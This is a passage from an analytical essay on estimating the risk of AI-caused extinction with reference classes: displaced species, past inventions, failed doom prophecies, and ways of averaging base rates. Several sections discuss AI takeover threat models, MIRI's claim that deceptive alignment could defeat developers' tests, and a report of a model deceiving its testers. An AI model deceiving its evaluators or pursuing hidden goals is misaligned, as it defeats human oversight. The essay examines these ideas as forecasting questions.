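Human power may owe more to culture than to individual brains. For most of their history, people had modern-sized brains but no cities or machines, and Carlsmith notes that a single uneducated human without tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. On this account, humans became powerful because they could accumulate knowledge and pass it on.

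That is a good objection to measuring power by brain size, but it gives little reason to think AI would be weak. Existing AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the culture that took people millennia to build. Carlsmith adds that artificial agents could also form groups and invent technology.

A believer in the gorilla argument can also reply that intelligence matters only above some threshold. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* observes that a fairly small set of adaptations separates humans from chimpanzees, yet lets humans do physics, software engineering and heart surgery. If control over other species depends on crossing that threshold, the difference between chimpanzees and mice is irrelevant because both are below it. The other great apes are irrelevant for the same reason, so there is no need to divide by eight. The animal record fits this explanation,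 but it also fits the explanation that humans were an exception for some other reason, and one dominant species is too few to tell which is right.

Carlsmith returned to the comparison in a 2024 essay, where he called it the "second species" argument and said it was far from airtight. He still likes it as a brief way to convey the concern, as when he says that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

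### Designing the newcomer

Chimpanzees didn't invent humans or steer their evolution, though, whereas people choose how to train AI systems, what to train them on and whether to release them. Carlsmith thinks this difference is more important than the one about mice. The animals in Freitas-Groff's table didn't have a say in the species that displaced them either. Freitas-Groff accepts that the estimates could be too high for this reason, but leans towards thinking they are too low, because AI might improve itself and because absolute as well as relative intelligence should matter.

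The protection that design provides depends on how well developers can choose an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have very little control over them. MIRI's *The Problem* says that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. An engineer writes a training procedure that adjusts a huge network until it performs well, but nobody specifies what goals the network acquires.

Soares and MIRI compare training to evolution to show how this could go wrong. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar and fat helped because it led them to nourishing food. Once people had the technology, they invented junk food and birth control, so the drives evolution gave them no longer reliably served reproduction. Someone watching early humans would have seen them eating well and having children, and would have had little reason to expect either invention.

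Soares compares the theory that developers are succeeding in making AI care about people with the theory that AI has strange drives that happen to produce helpful behaviour during training. Both predict a helpful chatbot, so seeing one has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change anyone's odds between them. Soares therefore looks at cases where the predictions differ, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though, when asked, they say they should tell such a person to get some sleep.

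Those failures are evidence that training is imprecise, but they don't show that the errors will grow into indifference to human life. Evolution is also an imperfect model of a developer, because it had no foresight and didn't test humans for unwanted traits such as a sweet tooth, whereas developers can examine a system and retrain it. MIRI replies that deceptive alignment could defeat such tests, and that a fatal mistake leaves no chance to try again. Carlsmith finds the evolutionary comparison somewhat sobering but leaves open whether human control will be adequate.

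Animals that people have deliberately shaped suggest a more hopeful comparison. kpurens mentions dogs, which became partners of humans, and farmers have bred many other species for docility. But no breeder has had to manage an animal more intelligent than the breeder. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow been able to align humans with their interests. Humans have options that ants could never have imagined, so it is hard to see what instructions the ants should have given. As in the AI case, the weaker party shapes a far more intelligent one, but the example is hypothetical and so can't provide a base rate.

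### AI as a rival

Classing AI with invading species treats it as an agent whose interests conflict with people's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stated this assumption explicitly in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, writing that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Some forecasters start from this assumption, treat disaster as the normal result, and ask for reasons to expect an exception.

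MIRI calls human extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt development, and its research leaders put the probability above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. The animal record alone can't justify a probability that high, since even the loss of large-animal genera was only 67%, without dividing that figure to account for other apes. An estimate above 90% must also rest on the argument that developers will fail to control AI's goals and that the resulting systems will defeat humanity. Lawfare, reviewing the 2025 book, judged that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled either point, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

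The assumption of rivalry may also become more accurate over time. The technology investor Elad Gil argues that AI is probably best seen as a tool in the short run, with the dangers of other tools, and as a competing species in the long run. If so, estimates of the risk by 2030 and by 2100 could reasonably use different reference classes, though neither the history of inventions nor the history of extinctions shows when to switch.

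## Earlier predictions of doom that failed

People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and it hasn't happened. Many sceptics use those failed predictions as the reference class for today's warnings about AI. Because they are comparing warnings, they don't have to decide whether AI itself is more like a steam engine or an invading species.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker cited earlier failed predictions of doom in a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, to argue against fears of AI catastrophe. His examples run from the Book of Revelation to placards announcing the end of the world in 1934, 1964, 2011 and 2017. He also cites computer experts, who warned in the 1990s that programs storing years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900, so planes might crash and nuclear plants might melt down. The evangelist Jerry Falwell thought this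 "Y2K bug" might be God's way of humbling America. Pinker spent that New Year's Eve in New Zealand, one of the first countries to reach 2000, and nothing happened. He considers annihilation by AI a "21st-century version of the Y2K bug".

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor gives a longer history of such predictions. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through air attack. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described bombs that could spread lethal fallout for years. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would exhaust its raw materials or poison the planet. Food and metals are now more abundant than when those books appeared. Landau-Taylor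 thinks modern societies are drawn to such stories and lose interest in each after twenty or thirty years. AI is the latest of these stories, though Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs judging on its merits.

People made the same argument long before they worried about AI. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) cited the nearly forgotten prediction of a population bomb as a reason to doubt that nuclear war would wreck the climate.

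### What a warning is worth

This reference class contains predictions, unlike the earlier ones, which contained inventions and species. Its record therefore helps us judge how strong a warning is as evidence.

Suppose someone puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% before hearing other opinions, and assumes a 95% chance that serious people would warn of a catastrophe if one were coming. How much their warnings should raise the estimate then depends on how often serious people warn about technologies that turn out to be safe. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for Ana and Ben.

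| Share of safe technologies that attract warnings | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Estimate after warnings | Estimate if nobody warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.06% | 0.5% |

In the bottom row, people warn about nearly everything, so a warning barely raises the estimate above the original 1%. A warning would lower the estimate only if people warned more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, and a history of false alarms is no reason to think they do.

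A poor record of predicting doom can still lower some people's estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. Someone who went from 1% to 8.8% because they trusted experts' warnings should return to about 1% on learning that experts warn about almost everything. The record gives no such reason to change an estimate that rests on arguments about how developers train AI systems.

Even in the top row, more than nine in ten warnings are false alarms, because catastrophes are rare. But a warning there still multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 9.5, so one can consistently believe that most predictions of disaster are wrong and that the next one should concern us.

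A record of constant failure does not show how much weight a forecaster's next warning deserves. Suppose two forecasters have seen a hundred inventions, all of them safe, and one warned about ten while the other warned about ninety. Every warning was wrong, but the first forecaster's next warning is much stronger evidence of danger because that forecaster raises fewer false alarms. Predictions of human extinction can only have a record of failure, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. This is an observation selection effect.

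Choosing a row requires counting the occasions when people didn't raise the alarm. According to Landau-Taylor's history, trains, mass production and electric light transformed daily life from the 1860s without any popular fear that they would end civilisation, although some intellectuals worried about running out of coal. Since the First World War, however, hardly a decade has passed without a widely believed prediction of technological doom. That people are predicting doom in 2026 is therefore almost worthless as evidence, but that they are predicting it from AI in particular is stronger evidence, because most technologies never attract such a prediction. How much stronger depends on whether the count includes fears that stayed obscure, such as those about particle accelerators and self-replicating nanobots.

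### Deciding which predictions failed

Some of the standard examples of failed predictions didn't clearly fail. The war Baldwin warned of began seven years after his warning, bombers burned cities, and about 7% of Europe's population died. He correctly predicted a disaster but overestimated its size.

Nuclear winter is a different case because the prediction is conditional. The theory holds that after a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. No such war has occurred, so the absence of a nuclear winter doesn't refute the theory. Smoke observations cited in Palladium are better evidence against it. Smoke from the oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as predicted, and wildfire smoke that reached the stratosphere in 2017 cleared faster than the models implied. Many AI warnings are conditional too. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster if somebody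 builds superhuman AI, so the absence of disaster before then doesn't refute them.

Precise forecasts are also easier to prove wrong. Ehrlich named a decade and was wrong. More careful writers describe a scenario or a model without giving a date, so nobody can ever prove them wrong, as Landau-Taylor complains. A list of failed predictions will therefore overrepresent bold forecasts.

Averted disasters are harder to classify. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have since phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that the layer should return to its 1980 level by the middle of this century, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025) says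 it is already healing. People avoided the worst damage because they believed the warning, so it would be unfair to the scientists to count it as a failed prediction.

On the other hand, if every disaster that fails to happen counts as averted, no warning can be wrong. Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for a quiet New Year's Day in 2000 to a salesman who credits his elephant repellent for the absence of elephants. The fair test is what would have happened without precautions. Y2K provides some evidence, because countries such as Russia and South Korea did little to prepare and had few problems.

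Defenders of the repairs have two replies. One, published in The Conversation, is that software companies sent their fixes all over the world, so the people who prepared protected those who didn't. The other appears in Barton's New Zealand Herald report on an estimate that hype about the bug had cost US$70 billion. The head of New Zealand's readiness commission objected that the estimate relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers.

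The economist John Quiggin, in *Y2K*, agrees that systems in which exact dates were critical needed repair. He still thinks, as he argued at the time, that most other organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. But researchers published almost no peer-reviewed work on whether the spending was worthwhile, and 25 years later few people have changed their minds. Some important programs probably would have failed without repairs. But the prediction that civilisation would collapse, which is the one that resembles a warning of AI catastrophe, was probably wrong whether or not anyone made repairs.

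An averted disaster was a real danger, so the warning about it was not a false alarm. Removing such cases from the false alarms lowers the share of safe cases that attract warnings, which makes the next warning stronger evidence of danger. The possibility of averting a disaster also affects what a p(doom) means. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) points out that taking a threat more seriously can lead people to reduce it. A forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody acts may have been right even if people act and no catastrophe occurs.

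### Warnings that people ignored

Critics of the argument from failed prophecies can point to warnings that were ignored. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected cases, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs, in which governments had early evidence of harm and acted late. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds tobacco and leaded petrol. By the sceptics' reasoning, these cases would show that people should believe warnings about AI.

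Lists of past predictions don't show how often warnings of doom come true, because whoever compiles them picks the cases by how they turned out. A list of failed prophecies leaves out the warnings that came true, and a list of ignored warnings leaves out the false alarms. CFCs can appear on both kinds of list. The European Environment Agency treats them as a danger that governments were slow to recognise, while Landau-Taylor mentions their replacement as an example of industry solving a problem that was supposed to be ruinous.

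Alexander argues that people who cite past panics should first show that panics are more common than ignored dangers. He suspects that nobody has done this or that it can't be done. Researchers have tried to measure how often warnings come true, but their results differ widely.

| Study | Starting list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Global Warming Alarm* | 26 alarms about human damage to the environment | None accurate |
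| Allan Mazur's study of health warnings | 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 | 18 valid, 13 not |
| Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner's study | 88 cases that critics called false alarms | 4 confirmed as false alarms |

In the first of these studies, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, asked experts to suggest past cases resembling the alarm over global warming and kept 26 of the 71 suggestions. The statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two cases he knew well in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong had scored that warning as wrong in direction, as though radon protected people, but most experts believe it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Their result, that none of the 26 warnings proved right, is less impressive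 if it counts a real danger as a false alarm.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the risk and later evidence had shown with high confidence that it didn't exist. Four of the 88 cases qualified, namely the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that even nonexistent risks could count as real under their criteria, for example if a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions were taken as true values. The requirement that a government had acted also excluded scares that officials had rightly ignored, which are false alarms for anyone deciding how far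 to trust a warning.

Mazur's study is the most useful of the three because hindsight had less influence on which cases were in the sample. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled the cases by 1977 because they were controversial at the time, and Mazur judged them a generation later with better evidence. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 58% of the warnings were valid.

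That would make a health warning strong evidence. If one product in a hundred is harmful, raising the probability of harm from 1% to 58% takes a likelihood ratio of about 137. But Mazur's cases concerned things like a contaminated food or a dangerous drug, so the 58% doesn't estimate how often predictions of human extinction come true. Warnings also have a reference class problem. The hit rate is over half for health scares and zero for predictions of the end of the world, and a warning about AI fits both classes because it concerns a product and predicts the end of the world.

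### Who is giving the warning

Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones when they were made. Warnings from scientists reporting ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings that appeared while the news was already full of other scares were true less often. The amount of publicity made no difference, so journalists' hype is no reason to dismiss a warning.

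These results are a good reason not to judge AI researchers by the record of street preachers. A scientist's warning usually depends on something other people can measure, unlike a preacher's date for the Last Judgment. But an AI researcher's p(doom) only partly fits Mazur's description of a reliable warning. A laboratory's report that a model deceived its testers is ordinary research, while Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgment that goes well beyond any experiment.

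Insiders know the technology best, and they have sometimes been right when their superiors were wrong, such as the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger. But they can also overrate what they work on. Programmers who spent years fixing date errors had good reason to believe in the Y2K bug, but the economist Quiggin more accurately predicted how much damage it would do to everyone else. An insider at an AI company may also have mixed motives, because a warning can threaten the company's share sale while advertising how powerful its product is.

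The best evidence would be AI researchers' own record of predicting disasters, but they have hardly any. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that even people forecasting when AI will match humans at most work lack past forecasts with known outcomes to check themselves against. So nobody can say from experience which row of the first table applies to AI researchers. Their warnings carry considerable weight if grouped with those of Mazur's scientists, but very little if grouped with *The Limits to Growth*.

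### Sagan's standard of evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who proposed nuclear winter, began *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) by accepting that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters" where less is at stake. In *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), Seitz complained that the evidence for Sagan's frightening claims never met that standard.

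There are two sound reasons to demand more evidence for some claims, and both concern whether the claim is true. An improbable claim needs stronger evidence to become probable, as Bayes' rule implies. A claim also needs stronger evidence if people often make false claims of the same kind. Landau-Taylor's demand for a complete argument with no missing steps relies on the second reason, because it is based on the public's appetite for stories of doom.

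Sagan's reason was that the stakes were high, but the size of a disaster is not evidence about whether it will happen. High stakes do make errors more harmful. According to Mazur, acting on a false warning wastes money, causes needless fear, and makes people trust regulators less the next time. Pinker gives worse examples. Fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles drove the arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003.

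But missing a real catastrophe is harmful too, and Sagan estimated the harm in the same article. If humanity would otherwise last another ten million years, extinction would prevent about 500 trillion future lives. By that measure, it would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people. Sagan therefore thought it wise to consider the worst case unless its probability was extremely small, which seems to be a lower standard of evidence.

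Sagan's two statements are compatible if they apply to different decisions. Scientists should check their work especially carefully before telling the public that everyone may die, because a false alarm does harm and makes people less likely to listen to the next warning. Governments may still need to prepare for a disaster that is far from proven, but neither rule is a reason to change one's p(doom).

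## Choosing among comparisons and combining them

Freitas-Groff's counts put the fifty-year risk of extinction between 0.6% and 6% when based on past inventions, and between 0 and 67% when based on displaced species. Failed prophecies give a reason to discount other people's warnings, but no figure. Anyone who wants a single prior has to pick one of these comparisons or combine them.

### Reference class tennis

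In reference class tennis, each side offers the class that supports its own conclusion and denies that the other side's class applies. Thompson considers whether AI is a normal technology to be the fundamental question in the AI debate, and it invites this kind of argument. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, grants that the record of the past two hundred years would be "much less reassuring" if AI were unlike every earlier technology, but denies that it is. The paper's opponents can accept everything it reports about the record and still reject its conclusion.

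In 2005, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether forecasters could take an outside view of AI. Yudkowsky wrote that an outside view needs cases that are close to repeated draws from one distribution, and that no past situation was similar enough to AI. Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that useful comparisons don't need such a strict condition. He even proposed a class for events that supposedly have none, made up of every occasion when someone predicted an unprecedented event. Researchers could count how often those events happened and how soon. Yudkowsky answered in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that if a class isn't immediately obvious, a forecaster can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

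Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* compares three reference classes for self-improving AI. A LessWrong user called taw put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson put it among the rare jumps in growth rates that came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky himself would have chosen the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, after which anyone who had expected things to continue as before would have looked far too cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled their class.

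Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works when new cases closely resemble past ones, as with Christmas shopping. In one experiment, people who planned their shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and those who didn't expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. They would have predicted more accurately by asking when they had finished in previous years than by planning. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions for self-improving AI, because it differs from farming far more than one Christmas differs from the next.

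Hanson objected in the comments that reasoning about causes also depends on abstractions, in this case "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that Yudkowsky should examine how well other people had done when using them. The objection is fair, because Yudkowsky's method avoids choosing a class of events but still assumes that what holds for intelligence in general will hold for AI.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". Kokotajlo had noticed people applying it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several models, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. Experiments had shown that reference classes improve some forecasts, and the shared name gave the other methods credibility from that evidence. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using, and to say "analogy" when the cases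 were few and the similarities loose. By that standard, most comparisons between AI and anything else are analogies. Calling them analogies makes it harder to end an argument by citing one, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose among them.

### Four rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class with adequate statistics. The philosopher Henry Kyburg later extended the rule to cases where the statistics are imprecise, and *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) describes a computer program based on his version.

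In Kyburg's version, the forecaster gives each class an interval, such as 30% to 50%, instead of a single rate. The forecaster uses the narrower class unless its interval is so wide that it contains the broader class's interval. If the intervals of two classes conflict and neither class is part of the other, the forecaster can't use either and has to look for a third.

Kyburg's version works for AI at first. AI systems are a narrower class than threatening inventions, but a few decades without an extinction are compatible with almost any rate, so the forecaster uses the rate for inventions instead. The method runs into difficulty when someone adds that AI may also belong with species that were more capable than their neighbours. If humans are the only such species, the share of large animals lost ranges from 34% to 67%, which doesn't overlap with the figures for inventions. A class of inventions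 that were also more capable than people would resolve the conflict, but it has no past members. *Multitudinous outside views*, a post by a superforecaster, describes the same problem in estimating how long Kim Jong Un will live. The best class seems to be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programme and was later killed, and Kim is its only member.

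In such conflicts, Loui's program falls back on treating the two classes as independent evidence, which amounts to multiplying their odds. Freitas-Groff's highest estimate from inventions is 6.3%, and the estimate from great apes is 6.25%. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.45%. Few people who found two comparisons that each suggested about 6% would conclude that the risk was under half a percent. The result is so low because the fallback starts from even odds and counts each low figure as a separate reason to go lower.

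A second possible rule is to choose cases by causal similarity, meaning cases in which the outcome came about the way it would with AI. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, argued that reference class tennis ends once people have a model that explains the cases. For example, when governments reward schools for higher test scores, the schools tend to raise the scores without improving the teaching. People can argue about which other policies resemble this one until they see that schools have both a reason to manipulate the measure and the means to do it. Understanding this mechanism also lets them predict the exceptions. A central bank can use GDP as a guide because a shoe manufacturer gains nothing by faking its sales to shift a whole country's GDP.

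This rule is a good reason to drop asteroids and exploding stars from any class meant for AI. It doesn't settle whether to compare AI with inventions or with species, because people disagree about the mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption and repeated repair to limit the harm from AI, while Freitas-Groff thinks AI might care as little about people as people did about other animals. If we knew which of these processes would govern advanced AI, we would have little need for a reference class.

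The third rule is to prefer larger samples. Armstrong distrusts patterns in a handful of cases because they may be coincidence, especially if somebody picked the cases to fit. This rule counts against Hanson's four jumps in growth, Yudkowsky's two transitions, and human dominance over other animals, which has happened once. It favours inventions, of which Freitas-Groff counted more than 80 that looked threatening. Sample size can't settle the choice alone, since it favours car recalls even more, and they are not the best guide to extinction. Even with a large sample, the estimate depends mostly on the starting prior, because no sample includes a human extinction.

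Armstrong makes an exception for human bias. For most of history, doctors were educated and respected but useless, so confident experts deserve little trust until they show that their claims are reliable. Forecasters can apply this lesson across centuries because it assumes only that human biases persist. It applies equally to experts who predict disaster and those who dismiss it.

The last rule is to use whatever has predicted well before, and it is the best of the four where forecasters can apply it. *Multitudinous outside views* gives a first-hand example from tournament forecasting. Rivals built models of asset prices from historical data, but the writer easily beat their scores by reading off the forecast implied by the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Questions about asset prices resolve every few months, so forecasters soon learn which method works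 better.

Freitas-Groff defends reference classes for AI on similar grounds, citing research in which forecasters who started from a base rate and then adjusted it did well. This research supports starting with a base rate but doesn't show which one to choose, since no reference class has a record of predicting extinctions caused by machines.

### Using all the classes at once

When no rule settles which reference class to use, forecasters can give weight to several. Freitas-Groff's 2023 exercise is the fullest attempt to do this for AI. It estimates the risk of human extinction using species, inventions and three other classes.

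One reference class consists of other threats to humanity that researchers have tried to measure, such as asteroids, supernovas, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The highest fifty-year figure among them, 0.056%, comes from extrapolating deaths in bioterrorist attacks up to eight billion. Freitas-Groff includes this class because AI is one of many things that people argue could cause extinction, and because killing every human is difficult whatever the cause. Freitas-Groff still expects the class to understate the risk, because an AI pursuing a goal, unlike an asteroid, could hunt down survivors.

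Another class is defective products. Manufacturers recall 59% of car models within fifty years, and regulators or companies withdraw about 1.4% of new drugs for safety reasons, but the chance that a particular drug kills its user is tiny. Estimates from this class range from 59% to about 1 in 5 billion, depending on which defect is treated as equivalent to a catastrophe. The last class is incidents involving existing AI systems, which Freitas-Groff trusts least.

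Freitas-Groff started by weighting the estimates equally, then gave near-duplicates less weight and departed from equal weights where the intuitive case for doing so was strong. Species got the most weight, other extinction threats got the second most, and the remaining classes got far less. The table gives the averages for extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
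|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Other extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI incidents so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% |

Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable ways of interpreting and combining the classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The table's figures cover the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, which would end in 2070 only if such AI had arrived in 2020, so the chance by 2070 should be lower than the table suggests.

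A parallel calculation estimates how much of humanity's resources AI would come to control, partly by counting governments and companies as superhuman agents made of people. The estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff suggests that the risk of all existential catastrophes, including permanent disempowerment, lies between the figures for extinction and those for resources. The resource figures need checking, though, because the published average for AI's share of the economy after fifty years is 30.5%, and a correctly weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value in the listed range, which is 34.3%.

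### Two ways to average

In the bottom row of the table, the choice of average alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than a hundred. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds, takes the root (square root for two estimates, cube root for three) and converts the result back into a probability.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a case in which one expert puts the chance of an event at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and the listener doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the arithmetic mean is justified because the event would happen 5.5% of the time over many such cases. The difference between the two methods is larger with extreme estimates. If one engineer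 puts the chance of a bridge collapsing tonight at 50% and another puts it at one in a trillion, the geometric mean is about one in a million, but most people would still stay off the bridge.

One argument for using the geometric mean of the odds is that extreme estimates may contain information. If the first expert has inside knowledge and lowers the 1% to 0.001%, while the second stays at 10%, the arithmetic mean barely moves, from 5.5% to 5.0%, but the geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 0.1%. The geometric mean is also consistent with Bayes' rule. Ana and Ben, who started at 0.1% and 10%, agreed that a test result multiplied the odds of catastrophe by ten. With the geometric mean, they get 9.5% whether they average before or after taking the test into account. With the arithmetic mean, they get 35% if they average before and 27% if they average after.

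A defender of the arithmetic mean can explain that gap. The test result was more likely on Ben's view than on Ana's, so Ben's view should get more weight afterwards. Bayes' rule raises its weight from 50% to 65%, which brings the second answer up to 35% as well.

In practice, the geometric mean has been more accurate than the arithmetic mean. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this in 2014 when they combined the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. But the two averages usually differ by no more than three percentage points if individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, so most of the evidence about which works better comes from questions where the choice makes little difference.

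The geometric mean also becomes zero if any estimate is zero, however high the others are, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest value. That is why the geometric mean for AI incidents is higher than the arithmetic mean in the table, which can't happen when both are calculated from the same small probabilities.

The two averages are sensitive to different choices of class. With equal weights on the five classes in the table, the arithmetic mean would be 2.6% and the geometric mean 0.09%. Dropping asteroids and the other extinction threats for lack of causal similarity would raise the arithmetic mean only to 3.2%, but would nearly quadruple the geometric mean to 0.34%. Dropping species would change the arithmetic mean more, lowering it to 1.6%.

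The arithmetic mean seems better than the geometric mean for AI, because the main classes rest on incompatible assumptions. If AI will affect people as humans affected large animals, the low base rate for asteroids is no evidence against that. The geometric mean suits estimates from forecasters who have each seen part of the evidence about one question. But the arithmetic mean gives the highest class great influence. A 10% weight on a class with a 50% base rate makes the average at least 5%, however low the other base rates are.

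### Whether any class is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject both choosing among these comparisons and combining them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that the usual candidates, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, give no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgment and that similarity comes in degrees, but they think extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for that judgment to support a number that a government could justify to its citizens.

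A forecaster without a good reference class might still earn trust through a good track record. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the experts, but they doubt that a record of predicting elections and wars carries over to forecasts of AI extinction. People would not start preparing for an alien landing just because someone who had predicted many elections correctly said one would happen within a year.

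A forecaster's track record can hide a tendency to exaggerate rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of every event. A second forecaster knows it too, but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Luck causes much larger differences in their scores. Each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under logarithmic scoring, which penalises forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, each would need about a trillion.

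These numbers follow from how the advantage shrinks as the floor falls. If the floor is ε, the advantage per forecast is roughly proportional to ε² under logarithmic scoring and ε³ under the Brier score. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ under logarithmic scoring and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, that gives 10⁸ and 10¹² forecasts.

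Such exaggeration could be detected empirically, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude otherwise. Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them alike, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough to detect the exaggeration under logarithmic scoring. Checking the low forecasts directly would take far fewer. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance, at least one will happen 95% of the time. A forecaster who gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and saw none of them happen has probably been exaggerating.

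Even this check helps little with AI. Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a much smaller one would take about 30,000 forecasts, and the evaluator would still have to decide whether the events forecast resembled extinction by AI. The 2022 tournament avoided waiting until 2100 by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method had worked for questions about Covid policy, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect that when there is little evidence to find, people will predict one another by staying close to the last published median.

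Freitas-Groff's reply to reference class tennis also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their base rates can indicate a reasonable range even if no single class is good. Comparing them also shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Most of the classes give figures well below 50%, so someone who expects extinction must either rely heavily on what humans did to animals or have an argument that doesn't come from base rates. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that if the uncertainty is too great for a high estimate, it is also too great for confidence that the risk is low.

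The reply exposes assumptions well, but its bounds depend on which classes someone thought to include. Neanderthals and all the other human species disappeared after modern humans spread across the world. Researchers dispute the causes, but a class limited to those species would have a base rate near 100%. Adding more astronomical hazards to the list, by contrast, would lower the geometric mean further.

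### How much choice is left

Under the four rules, a list of harmless inventions like the corkscrew can't justify a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe, and the single case of human dominance can't justify a probability of 99%. The rules also give good reasons to put little weight on car recalls and asteroids. The remaining comparisons are threatening inventions and displaced species, and the rules don't determine how much weight each should get.

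With the arithmetic mean, that weight largely determines the answer. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance that AI will affect people as humans affected large animals, and another gives it 50%. Even if extinction is impossible otherwise, their estimates are 0.5% and 25%. A third person who uses Freitas-Groff's weights and takes the geometric mean gets 0.03%. All three estimates are consistent with the evidence about base rates, yet the highest is more than 800 times the lowest.

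The superforecasters' 0.38% and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% both fall within that range, although they cover different periods. MIRI's figure of above 90% and an estimate of one in a million both fall outside it. Someone who holds either of those outlying estimates has to argue from what AI systems will be like and what people will do about them.

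## Presuming safety or presuming danger

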